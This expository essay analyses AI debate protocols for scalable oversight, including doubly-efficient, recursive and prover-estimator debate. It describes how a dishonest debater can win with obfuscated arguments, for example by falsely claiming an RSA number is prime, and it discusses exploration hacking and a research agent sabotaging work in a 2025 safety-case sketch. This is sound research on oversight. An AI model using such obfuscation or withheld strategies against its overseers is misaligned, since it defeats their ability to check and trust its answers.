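In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. A carries out the plan and documents each decision. Suppose A discards one study and states that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If B aborts there, human raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

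How close depends on a constant K, which measures how strongly the final result reacts to small changes in people's answers. Let M be the computation and O the oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

sup_x |P[M with O outputs 1 on x] − P[M with O′ outputs 1 on x]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where x ranges over inputs and z over questions to the oracle. In words, if no question's probability of "yes" changes by more than δ, the probability that the computation outputs 1 changes by less than Kδ.

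The theorem concerns problems where M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 if the answer is "yes" and below 1/3 if it is "no". An honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent when the answer is "yes", and a dishonest A wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B when it is "no". Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The judge asks O(K²) questions, regardless of the computation's length.

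That number is still enormous. The printed protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉ and has the judge draw

r = 192 d² log 100

samples. The proof needs the judge's average to lie within 1/(8d) of the true probability, except with probability 1/50. The standard bound it uses, the Chernoff bound, gives a failure probability of at most 2e^(−r/(192d²)), which is 1/50 for this r if the logarithm is natural. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. The judge tolerates a discrepancy of less than 1/(4d), or 1/600. In the caffeine example, nearly 20 million raters would have to look at one study, and A would win only if between about 74.83 and 75.17 percent of them saw the flaw. Doubling K quadruples the number of raters.

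These constants are there to make the proof work, and nobody has tuned them for practical use. A version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean uses different constants, and the paper recommends trusting the Lean constants where the two versions disagree. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023) describes the Lean version, which proves correctness and measures computation only by the number of questions to the oracle. Irving (2023) gives the core of the code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. At each step, A names a probability. If B accepts it, the program flips a coin with that probability. If B rejects it, the judge checks it and the debate ends.

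The step-by-step format brings back part of B's credit problem, because B now makes a decision in every round. If B loses without ever aborting, all its decisions to continue receive the same penalty, even if only one of them accepted a bad probability. When B aborts and wins, the judge has confirmed that one stated probability was too far off. The debate also stops there, so A has written no later steps that the verdict could penalise.

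Chance also adds noise. If the true probability of a 1 is just over 2/3 and both debaters state and accept accurate probabilities throughout, the coin flips still make A lose almost a third of the time. When that happens, a single-verdict update penalizes A's accurate statements, although no move caused the loss.

### Errors too small to challenge

When answers are noisy, a debater can also reach a false result without making any large error. Suppose a computation checks a contract with 1,000 clauses by asking one random person about each clause, and approves the contract only if nobody finds a flaw. Each person has a 0.0015 probability of finding a flaw. The chance of approval is 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 percent, so the right answer is "no".

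Suppose A now states a probability of 0 for each clause, so the contract passes every time. Each statement is off by only 0.0015, which is less than 1/600. A judge who used the settings for K = 1 would therefore side with A no matter which clause B challenged, and A would win with a wrong answer that no single statement caused.

One can still apply the definition of a decisive turn to this debate. If A had understated the first k probabilities and been accurate afterwards, the chance of approval would have been 0.9985^(1000−k), which passes one half at clause 539. But A's statement about that clause changes the chance of approval by less than a tenth of a percentage point, as do the statements just before and after it, so blaming clause 539 in particular would be arbitrary.

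The Lipschitz condition rules out such cases by tying the judge's tolerance to K. If every probability A states is within 1/d of the truth, A has in effect run M with a slightly different oracle, and the condition limits the resulting change in the output to less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. To change the answer by more than that, A must misstate at least one probability by 1/d or more, an error that B can detect and the judge can confirm.

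That protection can greatly increase the number of human answers needed. In the contract computation, changing each probability by 0.0015 changes the output by about 0.78, so K must be more than 500. The formula then requires over five trillion human answers, compared with a thousand questions in the original computation. The theorem saves work only if K is small compared with √T. Any computation with T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but a K that large saves the judge no work.

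*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, in its 2024 version, defends the condition by arguing that computations which violate it badly are hardly worth running. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of answering wrongly. These errors barely change the share who answer "yes", but they make the result wrong about 43 percent of the time if the task is to determine whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. This defense fits the contract example less well, because people do sometimes need a document in which every clause is right.

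### Checking without an opponent

The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues rely on robustness instead. A computation is ε-robust if it tolerates wrong oracle answers up to a fraction ε, so a dishonest prover must falsify more than that fraction to change the result. With ε = 1/100, 300 random checks have less than a 5 percent chance of missing every false answer. The number of checks needed grows as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

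A lying prover must settle on all its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. One protocol enforces this by having the prover commit to its answers with a cryptographic hash. Guan and colleagues use rewinding instead. In their test, the oracle was a small program that classifies handwritten digits from six pixels. On circuits that called the oracle up to 2²⁶ times (about 67 million), the judge needed a median of about 76 calls.

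Robustness limits the effect of a few completely wrong answers, while the Lipschitz condition limits the effect of slight shifts in all of them. A computation that asks 1,000 people and reports only the first person's answer has a K of about 1, so debate handles it well. But changing that one answer can reverse the output, and 300 random checks would probably miss it. Spot checks are also poorly suited to the contract computation, because a single reported flaw blocks approval. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle, because some outputs depend on all the answers at once.

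In a robust computation, no single oracle answer can be decisive, because changing one answer does not change the output. When a spot check finds a false answer, the judge has located a real fault, but only one of the many that the liar needed to change the output. Penalising that answer alone would still be useful for credit assignment, since over many runs random checks would penalise all the liar's false answers equally often.

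Both conditions take people's usual answers as the standard of truth, but many people can make the same mistake. In a post on systematic human error, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, where nobody knows which ones. Its proposed rule lets B reject and rewrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If the debaters' abilities are unlimited, A then wins only if its argument survives any set of errors up to that size. It is hard to choose the set of questions over which to measure the fraction, because trained debaters may steer towards questions that rarely come up in ordinary life and that people usually get wrong. The judge could then mark a correct step as false, and a trainer who used B's pointer would put the whole penalty on that step.

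### The price of a full transcript

The judge has little work to do because A writes out every step and B has to search through them. With halving, A states only one configuration per round. If the steps are written in prose, each must also be explicit enough for a person to judge it from the few earlier passages it depends on.

A more serious limitation is that such a transcript must exist. The theorems cover only arguments that people could check by reading them in full, given enough time and care. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that very capable AI systems may carry out computations that run in polynomial time but have no transcript of reasonable length that a person could verify. In that case, B has no step to challenge. The paper leaves open whether another design would let the honest debater win efficiently without a full transcript.

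## Subclaims whose flaw nobody can find

In recursive debate, A writes out only the parts of its argument that B disputes, so no full transcript is needed. When the argument is in ordinary language, A splits its answer into q subclaims and states an answer to each. B picks one to challenge, and after d rounds the judge checks a single leaf.

Splitting every subclaim would produce q^d leaves. With q = 4 and d = 5 that is 1,024 leaves, but in the debate A writes only 20 subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, hoped that writing fewer subclaims would help where a full transcript is too long to write. Suppose a model has learned shortcuts that solve a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full transcript would have a million steps. In a two-round debate, A writes the 1,000 steps and then explains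 only the one that B picks, for a total of 2,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate uses the example of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project. A writes the code and B reviews it. B says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. A traces the function on that input and gets the right value. B then disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a library function. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version the production system runs. With a full transcript, A would have had to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

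B wins this debate because it knows where to look for the flaw. In the halving protocol, an honest B can always find the false half by running the machine, but it has no such procedure for subclaims in ordinary language.

### The human debates of 2020

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, and the judge tried to pick the right answer. Workers hired through an online platform judged poorly at first, so the researchers added a screening test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them. An earlier report on the project, *Writeup*, says the team was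 by then doing most of its testing internally to improve the rules as fast as possible.

Dishonest debaters first won by dodging questions and using ambiguous words, so the researchers made the debate recursive. In each round, both debaters make claims and object to each other's. The debate then continues on one claim and its objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A dishonest debater could also make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers also let the debate continue on which answer the claims in that round really supported.

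These rules did not stop what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly locate it. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct one for every physics problem they had studied. At the early branching points they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every subclaim.

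A debater supports the answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. Formal logic gives an exact version. To defend a false statement F, the debater chooses a statement P that neither debater can settle, and claims both "P" and "P implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, because the first is false if P is false and the second is false if P is true. Each is equally likely to be the false one. A similar trick splits each claim again, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

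Researchers already knew that good play could be computationally infeasible for a debater. The new observation was that people could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language. But the evidence is mainly worked examples. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The examples therefore don't show how often a second expert would fail, or how often training would produce such arguments.

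### Why B can't win by saying that a flaw exists

If B could win by convincing the judge that A's argument contains a flaw somewhere, a dishonest B could make the same claim about a long, correct argument. In both cases, one debater says a flaw is likely and the other says it is unlikely. Checking individual steps would rarely tell the judge which case it is, because almost every step in the flawed argument is correct too.

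Honest arguments can also depend on many steps. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest argument trees, and each already had about 30 subclaims with less than half the tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater at a leaf, which they considered unrealistic. Even a judge who was 99 percent sure of each of 30 independent steps would give the whole argument only a 74 percent chance of being right.

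This undercut the researchers' hope that debaters could show whether an enormous argument was sound by exploring small parts of it. The hope rested on proofs that debate can solve problems in PSPACE and NEXP, but those proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. In the analogy with complexity theory, debate then covers not NEXP but MA, the class of problems where a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check a written proof of reasonable length. In practice, an argument would have to be small enough for random challenges to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be correct unless it had many flaws.

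### A number that both debaters know is not prime

In the standard example, N is the product of two large secret primes, and debater A claims that N is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without finding a factor.

A simpler test shows how this is possible. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Miller–Rabin is a stronger test of the same type.

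A now divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. For 91 it is enough to consider the numbers up to 9, because two factors larger than that would have a product above 91. With q = 4, A makes these claims:

| A's subclaim | True? |
|---|---|
| 91 has no factor from 2 to 3 | yes |
| 91 has no factor from 4 to 5 | yes |
| 91 has no factor from 6 to 7 | no, because 7 × 13 = 91 |
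| 91 has no factor from 8 to 9 | yes |

B can easily find the 7, but RSA-2048, a published challenge number, has 617 digits. If B could reliably choose the right half of the possible factors, about a thousand halvings would give it a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. So although B knows that one of A's subclaims is false, it has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate ends with a number that doesn't divide N, and the judge checks this by division and rules for A.

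Barnes and Christiano consider this example a simplified illustration and doubt that it would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could present a proof that the primality test works, and might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking that proof. Failure to find a flaw in A's argument would then be weak evidence that the argument is sound. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

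### What B learns from losing

Suppose A's argument has 1,024 leaves, as in a debate with q = 4 and d = 5, and only one is false. If B had unlimited computing power, its first wrong choice of interval would be the decisive turn. For a B with realistic limits, every interval looks about equally promising, so each choice has an advantage close to zero. A's decision to split the claim into intervals decides the debate instead, and the verdict rewards that decision.

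B correctly objected that N is not prime, but B loses 1,023 debates out of 1,024. With a baseline of 0.5, each loss gives the objection a multiplier of −0.5. In each loss, the judge has checked a true leaf, just as if B had objected to a true claim, so the verdict on that leaf doesn't show where the error is.

If conceding also counts as a loss, objecting is still slightly better on average, because it occasionally wins. But even a small penalty for objecting reverses this. Barnes and Christiano deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses where the debate continues, so that debaters don't ask the same question forever. If a win scores 1 point and each choice deducts 0.01, B loses 0.05 over five rounds for an expected gain of about 0.001. B would then learn in training to accept A's false claim.

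### One caught flaw in 1,024 debates

As with halving, A has little reason to tell the truth while B is guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by the reward gap, the difference between A's expected reward for honesty and for lying. An honest A always wins. If A lies and only one leaf is false, a B that guesses must pick the right one of q subclaims in each of d rounds, so the reward gap is

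Δ = 1/q^d

For q = 4 and d = 5, Δ is 1/1,024, so B catches a flaw once in every 1,024 debates on average. It takes about 3,070 debates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one catch. Errors by the judge make the gap even harder to detect. If the judge gets one leaf in a hundred wrong, those errors alone make A lose about ten debates in every 1,024, whether it lies or not, and lying adds only about one more loss.

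This is a failure of exploration, because B hardly ever tries a winning sequence of choices and training has almost no wins to reinforce. Credit assignment is the separate problem of working out, after a loss, which of the five choices was wrong. Both problems occur in debates about simple arithmetic, where B could learn to recognise the flaw. In that case, better credit assignment would also help with exploration. If a trainer could label B's choice in every round, a guessing B would get a positive signal for its first choice in one debate out of four, instead of only after a win.

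With an obfuscated argument, such labels wouldn't help. Telling B which interval contains a factor of one number doesn't help it factor the next.

| | B could learn to recognise the flaw | No feasible method finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for a B that guesses | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Effect of labelling every choice | B learns which subclaims to distrust | B learns nothing that helps with the next argument |
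| Wins after successful training | nearly all | still about 1 in 1,024 |

Early in training, a trainer who sees B lose can't tell from the verdicts whether B needs more practice or faces an impossible task.

### Allowing only arguments whose flaws can be found

Barnes and Christiano suggest restricting debate to a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Failing to find a flaw would then be good evidence that there isn't one. But it is difficult to show the judge that an argument belongs to this class. A physicist may feel from long experience that an opponent's approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but be unable to justify that feeling step by step to a layperson.

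Brown-Cohen and Irving explore a way for B to test whether A can answer the kind of question A's argument depends on. B multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. B knows the answer, so it can catch A if A gives a wrong one. If A admits that it doesn't know, B can use the admission against the original argument.

This works only if B can produce test questions with known answers that A can't distinguish from the real ones. For factoring, B can do this easily by multiplying numbers together. The post also gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. If the question is whether some input produces a particular fixed output, constructing even one example with a known answer is hard. A reader also objected that A could admit ignorance about the test question and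 still claim to know the answer to the real one. The reply was that B would need a reason to think the two questions were equally difficult, and that the authors didn't know how to state such an assumption in a useful form.

In a comment on the same post, Barnes suggested looking for conditions under which obfuscation is impossible. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy when the argument is about the factors of a large number, but it may often be difficult in other cases, and debaters may be able to recognise when it is difficult.

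### Assuming that every bad argument has a rebuttal

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski defends debate without relying on a tree of subclaims. He assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, which is an explanation of why it is bad, and that any bad defeater has a defeater of its own.

Under his scoring rule, the judge assesses the new argument after each turn as if nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation of the previous argument, and the other debater loses 2. In his example, one AI suggests spending a found $100 bill on a kitten. The other replies that the user's next apartment might not allow pets, so it gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then says that a friend would take the kitten, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2.

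The penalty is larger than the gain to discourage misleading replies. A misleading reply that the opponent refutes with probability p has an expected score of 1 − 2p, which is negative when p exceeds one half. If the penalty were 1, the expected score would be 1 − p, which is never negative, so a debater would have no reason to concede.

The primality example meets Demski's assumption, but B still loses in a recursive debate. The factor itself is a perfect defeater for the false claim that an interval contains no factor, and the judge could check it with one division, but B can't find it. Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that the argument therefore also needs to assume that debaters can find a defeater whenever one exists. In Demski's looser format, B wouldn't have to choose an interval, so it could at least cite the Miller–Rabin test.

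Shah also asked what happens if honest arguments have convincing but misleading rebuttals. If every statement has a successful reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Demski agreed that sufficiently capable debaters could then reach either outcome. He hoped training would still favour honesty because honest refutations may be much easier to find than misleading ones, but he did not claim to have solved the training problem. Two honest debaters also concede early, so they get little practice in refuting lies.

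### What the 2025 safety case takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research. Debate is supposed to train the agent to be honest.

The sketch assumes that the debate protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning. For this, it relies on prover-estimator debate, in which B assigns probabilities to all the subclaims instead of picking one. Whatever the protocol, the safety case requires a proof that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as expanding the whole tree and having simulated human judges decide every branch. If obfuscated arguments can win, the protocol can't meet this requirement, because the full tree would expose a flaw that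 the debate misses.

The sketch also assumes that training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this into three claims: debaters with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium, training has converged, and it has converged to that equilibrium. They would support the first with a proof and the second by observing that further training brings diminishing returns. They have only weak evidence for the third, because the efficient algorithms known to solve games of this type require all strategies to fit in a table, and the strategies of language models don't.

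Their main worry about the third claim is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. They don't know how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap.

Evidence that training has gone well would not rule out obfuscation either. B also stops improving when it faces obfuscated arguments, in the example above at one win in 1,024. One test the sketch proposes for exploration hacking is to keep training B while A's policy stays fixed. If A's reward doesn't fall, that counts as evidence that A wasn't holding back. But an A that wins through obfuscation would also pass, because more training wouldn't help B find the flaw.

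An early experiment suggests that the assumption about equilibrium is also a problem in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. The models had only about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations, so larger models might do better. However, Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if gradient-based training never reaches that equilibrium.

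## Rewarding every round: prover-estimator debate

In recursive debate, B can be certain that A's argument contains a flaw and still lose, because B has to identify which subclaim is false. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that the 2025 safety case relies on, drops this requirement. A, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. A then has to say which of B's estimates are wrong, and in which direction. If neither debater can find the flaw, B can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, which leaves A with no error to exploit.

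*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the situation to reviewing a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but neither its author nor the reviewer can say where they are. The reviewer can still do the job if it only requires expressing doubt about the code.

The protocol also rewards the debaters in every round instead of once at the end, so it might help with credit assignment as well as with obfuscated arguments.

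### The rules and the rewards

In the July 2026 version of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, A first answers a yes-or-no question x, and B states its probability p_d that the right answer is "yes". The debate then works down through levels numbered d, d − 1 and so on to 0. At each level k above 0 there is a current claim, to which B has already given the probability p_k:

1. A says that p_k is too low (A^k = 1), too high (A^k = −1) or about right (A^k = 0).
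2. A splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule called M_D, which everyone agreed on beforehand, says whether the claim is true given which subclaims are true. The rule might require all of them to be true, or a majority.
3. B gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from B's probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false for the moment, and M_D turns these marks into a 1 (the claim is true) or a 0 (it is false).
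5. A picks one subclaim to continue with. B's probability for it becomes p_{k−1}.

At level 0, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this judgement takes the place of M_D. A's reward at level k is

r_k = r^k · A^k · (M_D − p_k)

and B's is −r_k. The bracket compares what B's new estimates imply about the claim with what B said about the same claim one round earlier. A^k is A's bet on the direction of the difference. A gains if the bet is right and loses if it is wrong.

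The factor r^k sets the stake. The protocol uses r = 1/ρ, where ρ measures how strongly errors about the subclaims can affect the claim above them. Because k decreases by one each round, the stake grows by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 at level 0, where the judge intervenes.

A also receives a starting reward

r_init = r^(d+1) · 1(ẑ = A(x))

in which A(x) is A's answer and ẑ is a "yes" or "no" drawn at random, with probability p_d of "yes". The last factor is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. This is the smallest stake in the debate, and the only one tied directly to A's answer.

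### When B underrates a true claim

Take ρ = 4 and a single decomposition, so that d = 1 and r = 1/4. A correctly answers "yes", and B gives "yes" a probability of only 0.5.

| Stage | What the debaters do | Stake | A's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A answers "yes", and B says 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03 |
| Level 1 | A calls 0.5 too low, and B's subclaim estimates imply 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1 |
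| Level 0 | A picks a true subclaim that B put at 0.8 and calls 0.8 too low | 1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

These are averages. At level 1, A gains 0.125 if the draw makes M_D equal to 1, which happens with probability 0.9, and loses 0.125 otherwise.

A's total is about 0.33. If B had told the truth throughout, A would have received only the starting reward of 1/16, or about 0.06, so B lost about 0.27 because of its errors.

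B could have avoided the loss at level 1 by choosing subclaim estimates that also imply 0.5. But with ρ = 4, at least one of those estimates must be wrong by 0.5/4, or 0.125. A picks that subclaim and gains 0.125 at level 0, for a total of about 0.16. B therefore loses less by lying consistently than by lying inconsistently, and loses least by being honest.

### When nobody can find the falsehood

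In the earlier example, the false claim is that N, the product of two secret primes, is prime. A divides the possible factors into ten intervals. Exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. B knows that N is not prime, so it assigns a probability of 0 to the main claim and 0.9 to each subclaim.

A's starting reward is 0, because the random answer is always "no". At level 1, A calls B's 0 too low. B gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, and it says that exactly one of the ten is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, so M_D is always 0 and A gains nothing. If B had treated the subclaims as independent, they would all be true with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That would contradict the 0 B gave the main claim, and A would collect a reward for the difference.

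At level 0, A has to bet on a subclaim it can only guess about. If it calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of 0. Betting the other way also averages 0. A would have done better to answer truthfully that N is not prime, since B agrees and the starting reward would have been 1/16.

In recursive debate, B would lose nine out of ten such debates. Here its correct objection costs it nothing on average.

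This depends on A knowing no more than B about where the flaw is. If A planted the flaw and knows where it is, it can continue with the false subclaim, say that 0.9 is too high, and gain 0.9. Lying about N would then give A fourteen times the reward of telling the truth. When a reader raised this case in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving replied that the theory requires B to know what A knows. He suggested using similar models for both roles and letting B see A's reasoning or context.

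### How far a small error can spread

The number ρ comes from a condition called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever B's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), M_D gives the wrong result with probability at most ρε. A ρ-stable decomposition therefore magnifies B's largest error by at most a factor of ρ.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most published studies support it. If two thirds of them support it, B can make the claim look false only by wrongly marking at least a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies). To do that with probability w, B has to be wrong by at least w/4 about some study. This gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

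If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong mark reverses the majority. B can say that exactly one of the 50 is mistaken, with each equally likely. B then assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of the 50 and 0 to the claim, so ρ is 50. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, as with the intervals for N, ρ equals q.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the paper's earlier definition of stability, which required ρ to be below 1 so that errors would shrink on the way up. The earlier definition considered only estimates in which B's probability for each subclaim stays within ε of the truth, however the previous subclaims were drawn. Under this restriction, with three supportive studies and errors of 0.1, the majority comes out wrong with probability 0.028, so the error does shrink.

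But B can make errors that occur together. It can assign a probability of 0.05 to each of the three pairs of studies being false, and the remaining 0.85 to all three studies being true. Each study belongs to two pairs, so B's probability for it is again off by 0.1, but the majority is now wrong with probability 0.15, which is 50% larger than the error for each study.

A value of ρ below 1 can never cover errors of this kind, because B can put all its doubt on one combination that changes the result, and the result is then off by as much as the subclaims in that combination. The corrected definition therefore allows any set of probabilities for the combinations and lets ρ exceed 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that stability in this form is the same as a limit on fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to measure how easily small changes to the inputs can flip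 a function's output.

### What the protocol guarantees

Completeness means that an honest A can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a question if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its decompositions are ρ-stable. This holds whatever B does, even if B has unlimited computing power.

The choice r = 1/ρ makes this work. A consistent B can shrink its error by at most a factor of ρ per round, and the stake grows by the same factor, so delay doesn't make a lie cheaper. Here is what happens with ρ = 4 and two decompositions when B puts a true main claim at 0.2, an error of 0.8:

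| What B does next | A's reward at level 2 | At level 1 | At level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth about the first subclaims | 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays consistent for one round with an error of 0.2, then tells the truth | 0 | 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Stays consistent to the end, with errors of 0.2 and 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

The lie saves B 1/64 × 0.8, or 0.0125, of A's starting reward and later costs it 0.05.

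Soundness limits what a dishonest A can earn. For every strategy of A there is a B that holds A's average reward to

(share of questions A answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin that B can reduce by using more computation. This holds even if A's arguments are unstable or nobody can evaluate the subclaims. Stability therefore affects which questions the protocol can handle, while a lying A gains nothing from breaking it.

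B's probabilities can be inaccurate for this, as long as they pass every quick test that A could use to tell them from the truth. The proof starts with a B that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If A has a test that exposes these estimates, the proof shifts them in the direction the test reveals, and repeats this until no test works. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. It shows only that a suitable B exists and how large it has to be, and training would have to find it some other way.

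The required size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, since q subclaims have 2^q combinations of answers. The proof's bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theory treats q as a small constant. This fits poorly with the example of the studies, where having many studies makes a claim robust.

Together, the two guarantees imply that A should answer correctly on nearly all questions once the debaters reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a strategy first and B then plays its best reply. B has to go second because the proof constructs B's strategy for one particular A, by playing A against itself. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating B several times for every update to A, so that A always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it.

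The proof needs a very precise equilibrium. To keep A's share of wrong answers below 5ε, each debater's reward must be within η = ε/ρ^(d+1) of what its best reply would get. With ρ = 4, five decompositions and ε = 0.01, η is about 0.0000024, while the last round alone can give a reward of almost 1. B's size includes a factor of 1/η², or about 170 billion. These are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained B might need far less.

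### How much honesty is worth to A

In recursive debate with a guessing B, honesty can improve A's expected reward by as little as 1/q^d. In prover-estimator debate the gap is of order 1/ρ^d, so training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to notice it. The improvement depends entirely on the kind of argument:

| Each claim is true if | q | ρ | Levels d | q^d | ρ^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| most of 99 studies support it, and two thirds do | 99 | 4 | 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
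| most of 3 studies support it, and all do | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 243 | about 8 |
| all 4 subclaims are true | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| both halves of a computation are correct | 2 | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The new rewards do not widen the gap when a computation with a million steps is halved, but they do help when a claim has more support than it needs.

The count of ρ^d debates also ignores random noise in the rewards. At a leaf where B honestly says 0.5, A's bet wins or loses half a point. With ρ = 4 and five decompositions, A's starting reward is at most 1/4,096. If a trainer credited A's opening answer with the total reward, and every debate ended at such a leaf, the trainer would need more than four million debates to average this noise down to the size of the starting reward. A can avoid the noise by declaring B's estimates about right, but it first has to learn that its bets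 gain nothing on average.

### B as a value estimator

The round rewards resemble the corrections in temporal-difference learning, a standard tool for credit assignment in reinforcement learning. This method corrects a prediction by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the final result. If no reward arrives between two positions, the correction is the later value minus the earlier one, V(s′) − V(s). The bracket M_D − p_k has the same form, with B supplying both predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not draw this comparison, and it holds only in part.

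A value function in debate estimates who will win, whereas B's p_k is the probability that a claim is true. Between V(s) and V(s′), a player has made a move that may have changed its prospects, but between p_k and M_D, B has only seen the same claim broken into parts. A nonzero difference between p_k and M_D therefore shows that B's estimates disagree with each other, rather than measuring the advantage of A's last turn. In temporal-difference learning, the difference would correct B's estimate directly, but here it rewards whichever debater was on the right side of A's bet.

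An inconsistency also doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. With ρ = 4 and one decomposition, suppose B correctly gives a true claim a probability of 1, then gives subclaim estimates that imply only 0.6. The honest A in the proof always bets that a true claim should have a higher probability, so it loses 1/4 × 0.4, or 0.1, at level 1. B is therefore rewarded at level 1 for its first lie, when it should be penalized. At least one subclaim estimate is off by 0.1, and A can win the 0.1 back at level 0, so B gains nothing over the whole debate.

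When B lies consistently, the penalty falls even further from the fault. In the last row of the table for two decompositions, B's worst estimate was the 0.2 for the main claim, but the penalty comes only at level 0, when the judge examines a leaf that B put at 0.95. If a trainer credited each estimate only with the reward from its own round, the 0.2 would look like a small success, and the penalty would fall on the estimate closest to the truth.

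The same delay affects A, which earns nothing for choosing a subclaim in the round where it makes the choice. In the first example, A's choice of the subclaim that B had put at 0.8 led to the 0.2 at level 0 but did not affect the 0.1 at level 1.

A trainer can handle the delays by crediting each turn with all the rewards that come after it. This is more precise than a single verdict, because a turn gets no credit for earlier rewards, which it could not have influenced. A's choice of subclaim would receive 0.2 instead of the debate's total of 0.33. But the opening turns would still receive the sum of nearly all the rewards.

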